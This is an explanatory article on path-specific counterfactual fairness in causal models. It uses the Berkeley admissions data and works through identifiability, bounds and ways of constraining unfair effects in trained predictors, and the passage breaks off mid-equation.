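# Path-specific counterfactual fairness: constraining, correcting and bounding unfair causal effects

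## Fair and unfair routes from a protected attribute to a decision

Path-specific counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging whether a decision treats a person fairly with respect to a protected attribute, such as sex or race. It uses a causal model, which describes how facts about a person influence one another. The attribute can influence a decision by several routes, some of which people may consider fair and others unfair. A decision meets the criterion if it would have stayed the same had the person's attribute been different along the unfair routes only. Machine learning researchers developed the idea in the late 2010s to address automated decisions in hiring, lending and policing.

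### The Berkeley admissions data

The usual example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The copy of the data in the R programming language, described in R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, covers 4,526 applicants to the six largest departments. These departments admitted 1,198 of the 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of the 1,835 women (30.4%).

The gap looks quite different department by department. These are the figures in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a teaching page that takes them from a statistics textbook:

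| Department | Share of women admitted | Share of men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. But about half of the men, and only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If equal numbers of men and women had applied to each department, with the admission rates unchanged, 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have got in.

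In a causal graph of these two influences, let A be the applicant's sex, M the department and Y the decision. An arrow runs from A to M, because men and women tended to choose different departments, and another from M to Y, because departments differ in how many people they admit. A third arrow, from A to Y, represents any difference in how the college treats men and women who apply to the same department. M is called a mediator because A influences it and it influences Y. Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, adds the applicant's qualifications to this graph. Chiappa considers the direct route unfair, but does not consider the route through department unfair on the college's part.

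### Interventions and counterfactuals

A graph shows which variables influence which, but not how. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved term, and a probability distribution over the unobserved terms. Each unobserved term stands for everything else, unrecorded, about the person that affects that variable.

An intervention replaces one of the equations with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. This differs from selecting the people who already have that value, which can hide discrimination, as an example in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) shows. The attribute is a past conviction. Half the hypothetical population are men, and 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have a conviction. The employer hires 6% of convicted men and 20% of other men, and 1% of convicted women and 5%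 of other women. A conviction therefore lowers the chance of being hired for both sexes. Yet the overall hiring rates are nearly equal, 5.95% with a conviction and 5.15% without, because almost everyone with a conviction is a man and the employer prefers men. An intervention amounts to assigning convictions at random, which would make the rates 3.5% with a conviction and 12.5% without.

A counterfactual question is about a case that has already happened, such as what this applicant's result would have been if she had been a man. The calculation has to keep whatever is particular to her. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal Machine Learning* how this differs from predicting the effect of an intervention on a population. For the population, one draws the unobserved terms from their general distribution, whereas for a counterfactual one draws them from their distribution given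 what one has observed about the individual.

The calculation takes three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction. Suppose that A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, that M now measures how competitive the chosen department is, and that Y is the score an admissions committee gives the application. The equations (invented for illustration) are

M = 2A + U_M

Y = 20 − 3A − 2M + U_Y

and a woman has applied to a department with M = 5 and received a score of 10.

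- **Abduction** infers her unobserved terms. Her department gives 5 = 2 + U_M, so U_M = 3. Her score gives 10 = 20 − 3 − 10 + U_Y, so U_Y = 3.
- **Action** changes the attribute, setting A to 0.
- **Prediction** runs the equations again with her own unobserved terms. The department becomes M = 0 + 3 = 3, and the score becomes Y = 20 − 0 − 6 + 3 = 17.

If she had been a man, she would have chosen a less competitive department and scored 17. Her record determines the unobserved terms exactly in this model. Usually a record leaves them uncertain, so abduction gives a probability distribution over them and prediction gives a distribution over outcomes.

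### Counterfactual fairness, which counts every route

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this calculation into a test for predictors. Let Ŷ be the prediction or decision that a system produces, and X everything recorded about the person apart from A. The system is counterfactually fair if, for every record x, every outcome y and every alternative value a' of the attribute,

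P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a') = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides condition on the same person's actual record. Only the attribute differs, and with it whatever the attribute influences.

That last clause makes the definition strict. If we change the applicant's sex in the example, her department changes as well, and the test compares 10 with 17. Three of the seven points come from the direct route and four from the route through department, and counterfactual fairness rules out all seven. Kusner and colleagues proved that a predictor satisfies the definition if it uses only variables that the attribute does not influence, directly or through others. Sex and race influence much of what appears in a person's file, so this can leave little to predict with. To address this, Kusner and colleagues infer the unobserved terms and predict from those.

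They also showed why deleting the protected attribute from the data does not ensure counterfactual fairness. In their example, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. In a linear version, with A for race, X for the preference for red cars and U for aggressiveness, X = αA + βU and accidents are Y = γU. A predictor fitted to X alone overestimates the group's accidents because its members like red cars. A predictor fitted to both X and A is (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which equals γU because the second term cancels the part of X caused by race. The insurer therefore has to use race to make a fair prediction in this example. If the causal graph also had an arrow from A or X to Y, the same regression would no longer be counterfactually fair.

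Kusner and colleagues require fairness for each individual because requiring only that intervening on A leave the average decision unchanged is weaker. A system could meet that requirement while discriminating strongly against half the people and strongly in favour of the other half.

They saw that department choice posed a problem for their definition. In a supplement to the paper, they discuss a version of the Berkeley case and judge the route through course choice acceptable because applicants control that choice. They then sketch a path-dependent definition that keeps the acceptable variables at their observed values while the attribute changes.

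### Nested counterfactuals

Separating the routes in general requires giving A two different values at once. Y(a, M(a')) denotes the value Y would take if A were a and M took the value it would have had if A were a'. This is a nested counterfactual because it contains one counterfactual inside another. For the applicant above, Y(0, M(1)) is the score she would get if the committee treated her as a man but she still applied where she did. M stays at 5, so the score is 20 − 0 − 10 + 3 = 13.

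Nabi and Shpitser give Y(a, M(a')) a physical interpretation when the cause has separable parts. Smoking, for example, delivers both nicotine and smoke. Suppose smoke affects the lungs (M) but nicotine doesn't, and nicotine affects general health (Y) without going through the lungs. Then Y(a, M(a')) is the general health of someone with a smoker's nicotine intake and a non-smoker's lungs, which is roughly the situation a nicotine patch creates.

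There is no patch for sex and admissions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls terms of this kind "cross-world". No applicant both chooses a department as a woman and faces the committee as a man. This is partly why data may not determine a single value for the effects defined below.

### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, used nested counterfactuals to define effects along chosen routes. One of the paper's motivating cases came from employment law. In 1996, an American appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl read "everything else" as the values the other variables would naturally have had under the original sex.

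Another way to hold things equal is to fix the mediator at one chosen value for everybody. Pearl calls the result a controlled effect and distinguishes it from the natural effect with the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works on this patient only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has a controlled direct effect when aspirin is fixed at some positive dose, but no natural direct effect, because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated. In admissions, a controlled effect would describe what happens when everyone applies to, for example, department C, while the natural effect would describe what happens when people apply to the departments they would choose.

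Let a' be the baseline, the value of A from which we measure change. Averaging over the population (written E), the three basic quantities are:

Total effect = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a')]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(a, M(a'))] − E[Y(a')]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a'))]

The direct effect is the change in the mean of Y when A changes only along the arrow to Y and the mediator keeps its baseline value. Nabi and Shpitser define the indirect effect as the further change when the mediator also responds to A, so the two effects sum to the total effect. Chiappa instead defines the indirect effect as E[Y(a', M(a))] − E[Y(a')], where the mediator changes but A stays at its baseline along the direct route. The two definitions agree in a linear model but not in general, and under Chiappa's definition the direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect.

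We can estimate these effects from the Berkeley table if we assume that nothing unrecorded influences both department choice and admission. This is a large assumption, since the table doesn't include qualifications. With men as the baseline, the total effect of being a woman is 30.4 − 44.5, or about −14 percentage points. The nested term is the share who would be admitted if women's admission rates were applied to men's choice of departments, which is about 51.5%. So the direct effect is +7 points, in favour of women, and the indirect effect through department is −21 points. On Chiappa's version, the indirect effect is about −14 points.

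### Path-specific effects and fairness to one person

With more than one mediator, "direct" and "indirect" are too coarse. Add a second mediator L, which A and M both influence and which influences Y. Suppose we judge the direct route unfair, along with every route that starts with the arrow from A to M, and accept only the route from A to L to Y. The path-specific effect along the unfair routes is

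E[Y(a, M(a), L(a', M(a)))] − E[Y(a')].

In the formula, L takes the baseline a' from A because that arrow is fair, but it also takes M(a) because M passes an unfair influence on to L. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, an earlier version of Chiappa's paper, describe a method, which they credit to Shpitser, for writing such terms. One starts at Y and works backwards along the arrows, giving A the value a where an unfair route leaves it and a' where a fair one does. To get the result in a linear model, one multiplies the coefficients along each unfair route, adds up the products and multiplies the total by a − a'.

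A path-specific effect is an average, so it has the weakness that Kusner and colleagues saw in averages. Chiappa instead defines fairness for an individual. A decision is fair to a person if they would have received the same one in a counterfactual world where the attribute differed only along the unfair routes. For a woman applying to Berkeley, the decision should stay the same if the college treated her as a man along the arrow from A to Y, but she still applied to the department she chose. By this definition, the applicant in the worked example should have scored 13 rather than 10, whereas counterfactual fairness would require 17.

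Chiappa's algorithm reaches such decisions by correcting the individual's data. Other definitions can condition on different facts. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) includes Wu and colleagues' general path-specific counterfactual effect, which is defined among people who share any given set of observations.

### Who decides which routes are unfair

People must judge which causal paths are fair, because the data don't label them. Nabi and Shpitser call this a "domain specific issue" and give the example of a physical fitness test, which may be appropriate for hiring construction workers but not accountants, even though the graph for both jobs runs from sex to test result to decision.

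Even the Berkeley verdict is open to dispute. Kusner and colleagues accept the route through course choice because, they argue, free will overrides whatever cultural conditions led women to choose differently. Someone who accepts every number in the table but thinks that schools and families steered women away from certain subjects could mark the arrow from A to M as unfair. That would lead back to counterfactual fairness, which counts every route.

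A more basic objection is that one cannot change a person's sex or race and leave the rest of the person in place, because much of what it means to belong to a race lies in the schooling, neighbourhood and treatment that come with it. If so, there may be no such person as "the same applicant, but of another race". Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, each of which may be feasible even if all of them together are not. Experimenters make one such change when they put different names on identical job applications, which alters the race an employer perceives. The reply is most convincing for the direct route, where perception is what matters, and less convincing for routes that run through a person's upbringing.

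People must also choose the baseline. Chiappa takes men as the baseline in the Berkeley case, so women receive the decisions they would have received if treated as men, and men's decisions don't change. Pearl's formula for the court ruling also starts from men, and describes what would happen if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. Nabi and Shpitser formalise the same ruling starting from women, combining women's characteristics with the employer's treatment of men.

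The direct effect can depend on which group is the baseline. In the Berkeley table, it was 7 points with men as the baseline. With women as the baseline, it is close to zero, because applying men's admission rates to women's choice of departments gives an admission rate of about 30%, almost exactly women's actual rate. Women had a large advantage in department A, but few applied there, so their small disadvantages in departments C and E cancel it when the departments are weighted by where women applied. In a linear model, swapping the baseline would only have reversed the sign of the effect.

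## Why the data may not fix the effect

The direct effect of +7 points calculated from the Berkeley table depends on the assumption that nothing unrecorded influences both department choice and admission. Without such assumptions, many different values of a path-specific effect can be consistent with the same records and causal graph.

An effect is point-identified if the causal graph and the distribution of the observed data determine a single value for it. "Distribution" here means the exact frequencies that unlimited records would give, so sampling error is a separate problem. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, give a simple way to prove that an effect is not point-identified, which is to build two causal models with the same graph and the same data distribution but different values of the effect.

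### Two models of the same data

Let A be 0 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let M be 1 if an applicant chooses a competitive department and 0 otherwise. Suppose A influences M, there is no hidden confounder, and 30% of men and 60% of women choose a competitive department (the numbers are invented). What is the chance that a man who chose a less competitive department would have chosen a competitive one if he had been a woman?

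There are only four ways in which a person's choice can depend on their sex. Wu and colleagues' response-function variables, which they use to compute bounds, label people in the same way. Here are two models that divide the applicants differently among the four:

| Choice as a man | Choice as a woman | Share in model 1 | Share in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less competitive | Less competitive | 40% | 10% |
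| Less competitive | Competitive | 30% | 60% |
| Competitive | Less competitive | 0% | 30% |
| Competitive | Competitive | 30% | 0% |

In both models, the last two rows add up to 30%, the share of men who choose a competitive department. The second and fourth rows add up to 60%, the share of women who do. The average effect of A on M is therefore 0.3 in both.

The man belongs to the first or second row, which together hold 70% of applicants in both models. The chance that he belongs to the second is 30/70, or 0.43, in model 1 and 60/70, or 0.86, in model 2. Any model that fits the data must give a chance within this range, because the second and fourth rows must add up to 60% and the fourth must hold between 0% and 30%.

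This difference also changes the effect on admission. Suppose the less competitive departments admit 50% of applicants and the competitive ones 10%, regardless of sex. Changing this man's sex along the route through department would lower his chance of admission from 50% to 33% in model 1 and to 16% in model 2.

If we also assume that nobody would choose a competitive department as a man and a less competitive one as a woman, the third row is empty and only model 1 remains. This is called a monotonicity assumption. The worked example in the previous section had a single answer because its equations added the same amount to M for every woman. Shpitser and Pearl point out that linear models identify every counterfactual.

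### A hidden common cause: the bow

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) collects three small graphs that prevent identification. The simplest is the bow, in which A influences Y and a hidden confounder influences both.

Suppose A and Y are both 1 for half the population and both 0 for the other half. In one model, Y takes its value from A. In another, A and Y both take their values from a hidden variable U, and A has no effect on Y. Both models produce the same data, but changing A would change Y for everyone in the first model and for nobody in the second.

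An experiment can identify the effect of A on Y in a bow. If a coin toss sets A, U no longer influences it, so any remaining association between A and Y is due to A. Nobody can assign sex or race this way, but a bow can also occur further along a route, such as between an applicant's choice of department and the committee's decision, since unrecorded qualifications could influence both.

### A mediator that needs two values: the kite

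Now suppose there are no hidden confounders. An employer may take account of a candidate's years of experience (M), but it is unfair to take account of their last salary (L), which depends on experience. The candidate's sex influences experience, so the fair route is A → M → Y and the unfair one is A → M → L → Y. With no other arrows in the graph, the effect along the unfair route depends on the nested counterfactual

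Y(M(a'), L(M(a))).

M takes its baseline value where it influences Y directly, and its changed value where it influences L. Calculating the average of this quantity requires knowing the proportion of people whose M(a) and M(a') differ. That proportion is different in the two models in the table, at 30% in model 1 and 90% in model 2.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) named the underlying structure the kite graph in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. All of these except the headaches directly affect survival.

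One way to study how AZT and antibiotics interact is to ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. This effect cannot be identified, even from experiments, because it depends on two values of pneumonia for the same patient. The value with AZT determines pneumonia's direct effect on survival, and the value without AZT determines its effect on antibiotic use. The corresponding effect for painkillers can be identified because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so it depends on only one value of headaches.

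Avin and colleagues proved that, without hidden confounders, this is the only obstacle to finding an average path-specific effect from experiments. They also showed that every identifiable effect is equivalent to one in which the chosen and excluded routes separate at the arrows leaving A. The data can therefore determine the effect if the employer treats all the consequences of experience as fair, or all of them as unfair, but not if the employer accepts some and rejects others.

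### Conditioning on what happened: the w graph

The question about the man and his department was hard to answer, even without a second mediator or a hidden confounder, because he had already made a choice that a change of sex might have altered. His actual and counterfactual choices share an unobserved term, but each has its own value of A. If we draw arrows to each choice from its value of A and from the shared term, they form a w, and Shpitser and Pearl call this structure the w graph.

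We can take some facts about a person into account and still calculate the effect from the data. Suppose a woman has applied to Berkeley's department D and is waiting for the decision, and that nothing unrecorded influences both department choice and admission. Changing her sex along the direct route doesn't change her department, so her chance of admission if treated as a man is 33%, the rate for men in department D.

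A rejected applicant would want to know whether she would have got in as a man, but once the department has rejected her, that figure no longer applies. Department D admitted 35% of women and rejected 65%. The 33% of women it would admit if they were treated as men may all be among those it admitted, in which case a rejected woman's chance would have been zero. Or they may all be among those it rejected, in which case her chance would have been 33/65, or 51%. For a woman rejected by department A, which admitted 82% of women and 62% of men, the same reasoning allows any value from 0 to 100%.

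Conditioning on the attribute alone is less of a problem. If A has two values, then

P(Y(1) = 1) = P(A = 1) P(Y = 1 | A = 1) + P(A = 0) P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0).

An experiment on A would give the left-hand side, and ordinary records give everything on the right except the last term, so we can solve for that term. This works for any causal graph. With three or more racial groups, the equation would have more than one unknown, and Shpitser and Pearl show that whether we can solve it then depends on the structure of the graph.

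The statistician A. P. Dawid argued that researchers should avoid counterfactual analysis because nobody can test counterfactuals directly. One reply is that researchers need this analysis to find out which counterfactuals experiments can settle and what assumptions would settle the others. The strength of this reply depends on the assumptions available. Linearity would be a sufficient assumption, but a decision to admit or reject an applicant is not a linear function of anything in the applicant's file.

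### Conditional and counterfactual effects

Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, also restrict an effect to a group, but they condition on the value a variable would have under the intervention, whereas a counterfactual effect conditions on the value it actually had.

In the table of department choices, suppose we intervene to make everyone a woman and condition on M = 0. The conditional effect then covers the people who would choose a less competitive department as women (first and third rows). The counterfactual effect for men with M = 0 covers the men who actually chose such a department (first and second rows). If we condition on a variable that A doesn't influence, such as age, the two groups are the same.

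Malinsky and colleagues suggest using conditional effects to limit unfairness within subpopulations, and they give an algorithm that finds a formula for such an effect whenever one exists. But a complaint about a particular decision concerns what happened to a particular person, so it calls for the counterfactual version of the effect. The data may not fix even the conditional version. In one of their graphs, the data fix the average path-specific effect but not the effect among people with a given value of a background variable C.

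### Recanting districts

Hidden confounders and conflicting values can also combine. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) gives a test that covers both problems for average path-specific effects.

We first remove A from the graph, along with any variable that doesn't influence Y, and sort the remaining variables into districts. Two variables are in the same district if a hidden confounder links them, directly or through a chain of other variables linked this way. A variable with no such links is its own district. A district is recanting if A has arrows into it that begin both a fair path to Y and an unfair one. A single arrow can begin both, as in the kite. The name refers to a witness who changes their story, because the district would have to respond to one value of A for some paths and another for the rest.

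Shpitser proved that experiments can determine the effect if and only if there is no recanting district. If there is none, observational data are enough whenever they determine the total effect of A on Y.

We can apply this to the graph with two mediators from the previous section. A influences M, L and Y, M influences L and Y, and L influences Y. Only the path A → L → Y is fair. Whether a hidden confounder does any harm depends on where it is:

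| Variables that share a hidden confounder | Districts | Recanting district? |
|---|---|---|
| None | {M}, {L}, {Y} | No |
| M and Y | {M, Y}, {L} | No |
| M and L | {M, L}, {Y} | Yes |
| L and Y | {M}, {L, Y} | Yes |

A confounder of M and Y is harmless here because both of the arrows from A into their district are unfair. In the first two rows, provided that no hidden confounder affects A itself, the nested term has the formula

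E[Y(a, M(a), L(a', M(a)))] = Σ E[Y | a, m, l] P(l | a', m) P(m | a),

where the sum runs over all values m and l of the mediators. Every term on the right is an ordinary frequency or average that one can read from the records.

The direct effect may not be identifiable in the simpler Berkeley graph, where department is the only mediator. If unrecorded qualifications influence both department choice (M) and admission (Y), then M and Y form one district, with a fair arrow from sex (A) into M and an unfair arrow from A into Y. In that case, even experiments on sex and department choice could not determine the direct effect.

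### Race, oxygen readings and ventilation

The same problem arises in intensive care. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high for patients with dark skin, so doctors who rely on them may underestimate how much help these patients need with breathing. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much race affects the use of invasive ventilation through its effect on oxygen readings, in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*.

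In their graph, A is the patient's race and Y is either whether the patient receives invasive ventilation or for how long. One mediator, L, consists of the oximeter reading, a more accurate measurement from arterial blood and the difference between the two. The other, M, contains the remaining measurements made after admission, such as laboratory results and vital signs. With a for Black and a' for White, the effect is

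E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a), L(a', M(a)))].

The second term is the one in the formula above, except that Zhang and colleagues also adjust for age, gender and earlier illnesses. They applied it to 37,222 admissions in eICU, a database of hospitals across the United States, and 4,897 in MIMIC-IV, from one hospital in Boston:

| Effect through oxygen readings, Black relative to White patients | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
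|---|---|---|
| Share receiving invasive ventilation | −0.21 points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration of ventilation | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The effect on who receives ventilation is tiny, while the effect on its duration is larger, especially in Boston. This larger effect may not come entirely from faulty readings, because L also includes the patient's true oxygen level.

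These results assume that no hidden confounder influences both M and L. An unrecorded lung condition could easily influence both by changing a patient's oxygen level and their other test results. M and L would then form a recanting district. Zhang and colleagues show that the calculation would need the joint probability of M(a) and L(a', m), in which the same patient is both Black and White. They acknowledge that the true effect would not be identifiable and that any estimate of it would be inaccurate. The narrow confidence intervals do not rule out this error, since they only measure how much the estimates vary from sample to sample.

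### What more data and experiments can add

Ten times as many admissions would narrow those intervals further but would not make a hidden confounder less likely. In the department example, more applicants would give more precise estimates of the 30% and the 60%, but both models predict those same figures. Wu and colleagues note that statistical methods such as maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the data most probable, cannot distinguish between models of this kind. They make this point about Chiappa's method, though whether a latent-variable model avoids the problem is disputed. A program that fits only one form of model will still produce a single estimate, but that estimate depends partly on the form its designers chose.

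Collecting different data can help, such as recording the lung condition so that it is no longer hidden, or running experiments. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) gives an algorithm that determines whether a particular mix of observational and experimental data is enough to identify a nested counterfactual.

No experiment on A could separate the two models of department choice. Each person would take part as either a man or a woman, so the experiment would again show that 30% choose a competitive department as men and 60% as women. Shpitser mentions a possible exception when one can return the subject to their original state and try again, as when a drug washes out of a patient's body, but an upbringing can't be undone in this way.

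Suppose instead that experimenters could set both A and M. They would learn how Y responds to each combination, and how M responds to A. To get from there to the nested counterfactual, Shpitser uses the equation

P(Y(1, M(0)) = y) = Σ P(Y(1, m) = y) P(M(0) = m),

summed over the values of M. This holds if Y(1, m) and M(0) are independent, so that the department someone would choose as a man tells us nothing about how the committee would treat them as a woman in any given department. The assumption follows if the unobserved terms in the structural causal model are independent. Nobody can test it, because it concerns the same person under two values of A.

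*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes an invented medical case in which the assumption fails but experiments would not reveal the failure. The variable A is whether a person in a poor district joins a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. The drug sometimes harms the eyes, and a clinic treats this harm only for people in the trial. People also vary in how willing they are to accept medical care.

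Outside the trial, willingness influences whether people take the drug (M) but has no other influence on their sight (Y), because they can't use the clinic. Inside the trial, the drug is assigned at random, but the more willing participants use the clinic and keep better sight. So willingness never influences M and Y separately in the same setting, and experiments would find no hidden confounder. But it does link whether a person would take the drug outside the trial to the sight they would have inside it, and the nested counterfactual combines the two.

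Without the assumption, we can still bound the direct effect. Robins and colleagues give a formula for the case where M and Y each have two values. As a rough illustration, we can group Berkeley's departments A and B together and the other four together. With men as the baseline, the direct effect of being a woman is about +9 points if the assumption holds. Without it, the effect could be anywhere from −13 to +33 points, so we can't tell from the data alone whether it favoured women or men.

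Robins and colleagues recommend dividing A into parts that experimenters can set separately, as in the experiments with names on job applications. The average result of such an experiment measures a direct effect without the untestable assumption. Dividing A would not help with a kite, where M, rather than A, has to take two values.

If a computer program makes the decision, one can run it twice on the same record, changing only A, and see both decisions for one person, including someone the program has already rejected. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the unknown equation for Y in their model with the program itself. But nobody can rerun the choices and experiences that produced the rest of the record, so any effect that passes through them may still have a range of possible values.

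## Constraining the model's parameters

If the data do fix the unfair effect, designers can calculate it and train a program so that it comes out at or near zero. In the simplest case they only have to restrict one number. Suppose a linear model predicts Y from the protected attribute A, a mediator M and background variables C, such as age, that A doesn't influence:

Y = w₀ + w_A A + w_M M + w_C C

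The direct effect of A is w_A per unit of A. Setting w_A to zero is the same as leaving A out of the regression. But many models are not linear, and an unfair path through a mediator involves several coefficients.

### Altering the decision's probability table

In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) work with data in which each variable takes only a few values. They describe each variable by a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. In their example, race can influence a bank's loan decision by three routes: directly, through the applicant's ZIP code, and through income. They count the first two as discriminatory and accept the third.

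Their procedure estimates the direct effect and the effect through variables such as ZIP code, and compares each with a tolerance τ. They use 0.05, which they attribute to British legislation of 1975 on sex discrimination. If either effect is larger, the procedure replaces the table for Y and leaves the other tables alone. The new table minimises

Σ (P'(v) − P(v))²,

where v runs over all combinations of values of all the variables, P is the original distribution and P' the new one. Both effects must stay at or below τ, whichever group is the baseline. They are linear in the entries of the table, so this is a quadratic programming problem, which standard software can solve. The procedure then generates a new dataset from the altered tables, and designers can train any classifier on it.

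The first test used the Adult dataset of American incomes, with sex as A, income as Y and marital status as the unfair mediator. The procedure reduced the effect through marital status from 0.175 to 0.049. In Dutch census data, it reduced the direct effect of sex on occupation from 0.220 to 0.050. Both final effects were at or just below the tolerance because reducing them further would have required changing the data more.

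Classifiers trained on the altered Adult data also kept the effect within the tolerance on new records, at about 0.04. An earlier method altered the other variables instead of the table for Y. It reduced the effect to 0.050 in the training data, but in the classifiers' predictions it was about 0.17.

When the effect isn't identifiable, as in a kite, the procedure deletes arrows into Y until it is. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success", because an effect in the altered graph may differ from the effect in the world. Their objection is strongest when Y is an event such as reoffending, because nobody can delete the causes of such an event. If Y is the bank's own decision, deleting an arrow means the bank stops using a piece of information. This blocks the unfair path, but it also rules out any legitimate use of that information.

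### Cancelling a route in a linear model

Judging every path separately can be tedious, so Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label variables instead. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way people accept, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. A proxy is one that A influences but that people think should not affect the decision, such as a name or the languages someone speaks at home. A sceptic would object to every path from A to the decision that has no resolving variable on it, while a more benevolent observer would object only to paths that run through a proxy.

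Write Q for the proxy, and do(Q = q) for an intervention that sets it to q. A decision rule shows no proxy discrimination if, for all values q and q',

P(Y | do(Q = q)) = P(Y | do(Q = q')).

As in the experiments with names on job applications, nobody has to imagine a change of race.

Leaving Q out of the decision rule isn't enough if Q also influences other inputs. Suppose X is another input and

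Q = α₁A + U_Q

X = α₂A + βQ + U_X

Y = λ_Q Q + λ_X X.

Substituting the equation for X into the one for Y gives

Y = (λ_Q + λ_X β)Q + λ_X(α₂A + U_X).

The proxy's influence on Y cancels out if λ_Q = −λ_X β, and the rule becomes Y = λ_X(X − βQ). Training then only has to find λ_X. In an invented example, X is a test score, and Q is 1 for people who speak another language at home, which lowers their score by 4 points. Then β is −4, and the rule adds 4 points to their scores. The designers need the proxy to remove its influence, just as the insurer in the red car example needed to know people's race.

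They also need β, the causal effect of Q on X. In this graph A influences both Q and X, so the gap in average scores between people with Q = 1 and Q = 0 would mix β with the effect of A. A correction based on that gap would be the wrong size.

The sceptic's version is harder to satisfy. It replaces Q with a resolving variable E, and the rule must cancel the route A → X → Y while keeping the influence of E. If the rule uses only E and X, the obvious solution is to set λ_X to zero, but this discards X, including the part of it that comes from E. If the rule may also include a term λ_A A, designers can set λ_A = −λ_X α₂ and keep X. A policy that forbids using the protected attribute would therefore rule out the more accurate solution.

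### A nearby "fair world"

Nabi and Shpitser extended the idea of a constraint to any identifiable path-specific effect and to a wide range of statistical models. Let L(θ) be the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the recorded data, and let g(θ) be the model's estimate of the unfair effect. Training then solves the problem

maximise L(θ) subject to ε₁ ≤ g(θ) ≤ ε₂,

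where people choose the limits ε₁ and ε₂, usually so that little or no effect remains.

The solution approximates a distribution p*, called a "fair world". p* is the closest distribution to the real distribution p among all those whose unfair effect lies within the limits. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse one distribution accounts for data drawn from the other.

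If only the direct effect is unfair, one choice for g is the average, over the people in the data, of

Σ {E[Y | a, m, c] − E[Y | a', m, c]} P(m | a', c),

summed over the values m of the mediator. This expression contains a model of Y and a model of M, and training can bring it within the limits by changing either. The distribution of mediators in the fair world may therefore differ from the real one.

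This causes a problem when a new person applies. Their value of M comes from the real world, and if the program combines it with a model of Y from the fair world, nothing guarantees that the unfair effect stays within the limits. Nor is there a unique answer to what this person's M would have been in the fair world. Nabi and Shpitser therefore disregard the recorded value and average over the possible ones:

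Ŷ = Σ E*[Y | a, m, c] P*(m | a, c),

where the asterisks mark the fair world. Suppose M is relevant work experience, and 40% of applicants of a certain sex and age have it in the fair world. If the predicted chance of doing the job well is 70% with experience and 20% without, everyone of that sex and age receives a prediction of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, whether they have any experience or not. Nabi and Shpitser consider some such loss of information unavoidable, a view that others later disputed.

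They tried the method on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They treated the direct effect of race as unfair and the effect through prior convictions as fair. Without a constraint, the direct effect of changing a defendant's race from white to Black was to multiply the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping this factor between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out altogether lowered it to 64.0%. On the Adult data, where they also treated the effect through marital status as unfair, the factor was 3.16 before the constraint, and the loss of accuracy was larger.

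A constraint can also appear to hold when it doesn't. In a simulation with a direct effect of about 3, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately used a wrong model for Y. After training, the estimate from that model was within 0.5 of zero, but the estimate was still 3.07 when they used a method that tolerates errors in the model for Y. They therefore recommend estimators that depend on the models for A and M rather than the model for Y, or that remain accurate when any two of the three models are correct.

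### Keeping the individual's information

In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) try to fix two weaknesses of this method. The constraint is a complicated function of many parameters, so software may return a poor solution. Averaging over the mediators also makes the predictions less accurate.

For the first problem, they rewrite the model so that the unfair effect becomes one of its coefficients. For a direct effect with A = 0 as the baseline, the equation is

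E[Y | A, M, C] = f(A, M, C) − f̄(A) + w₀ + w_A A.

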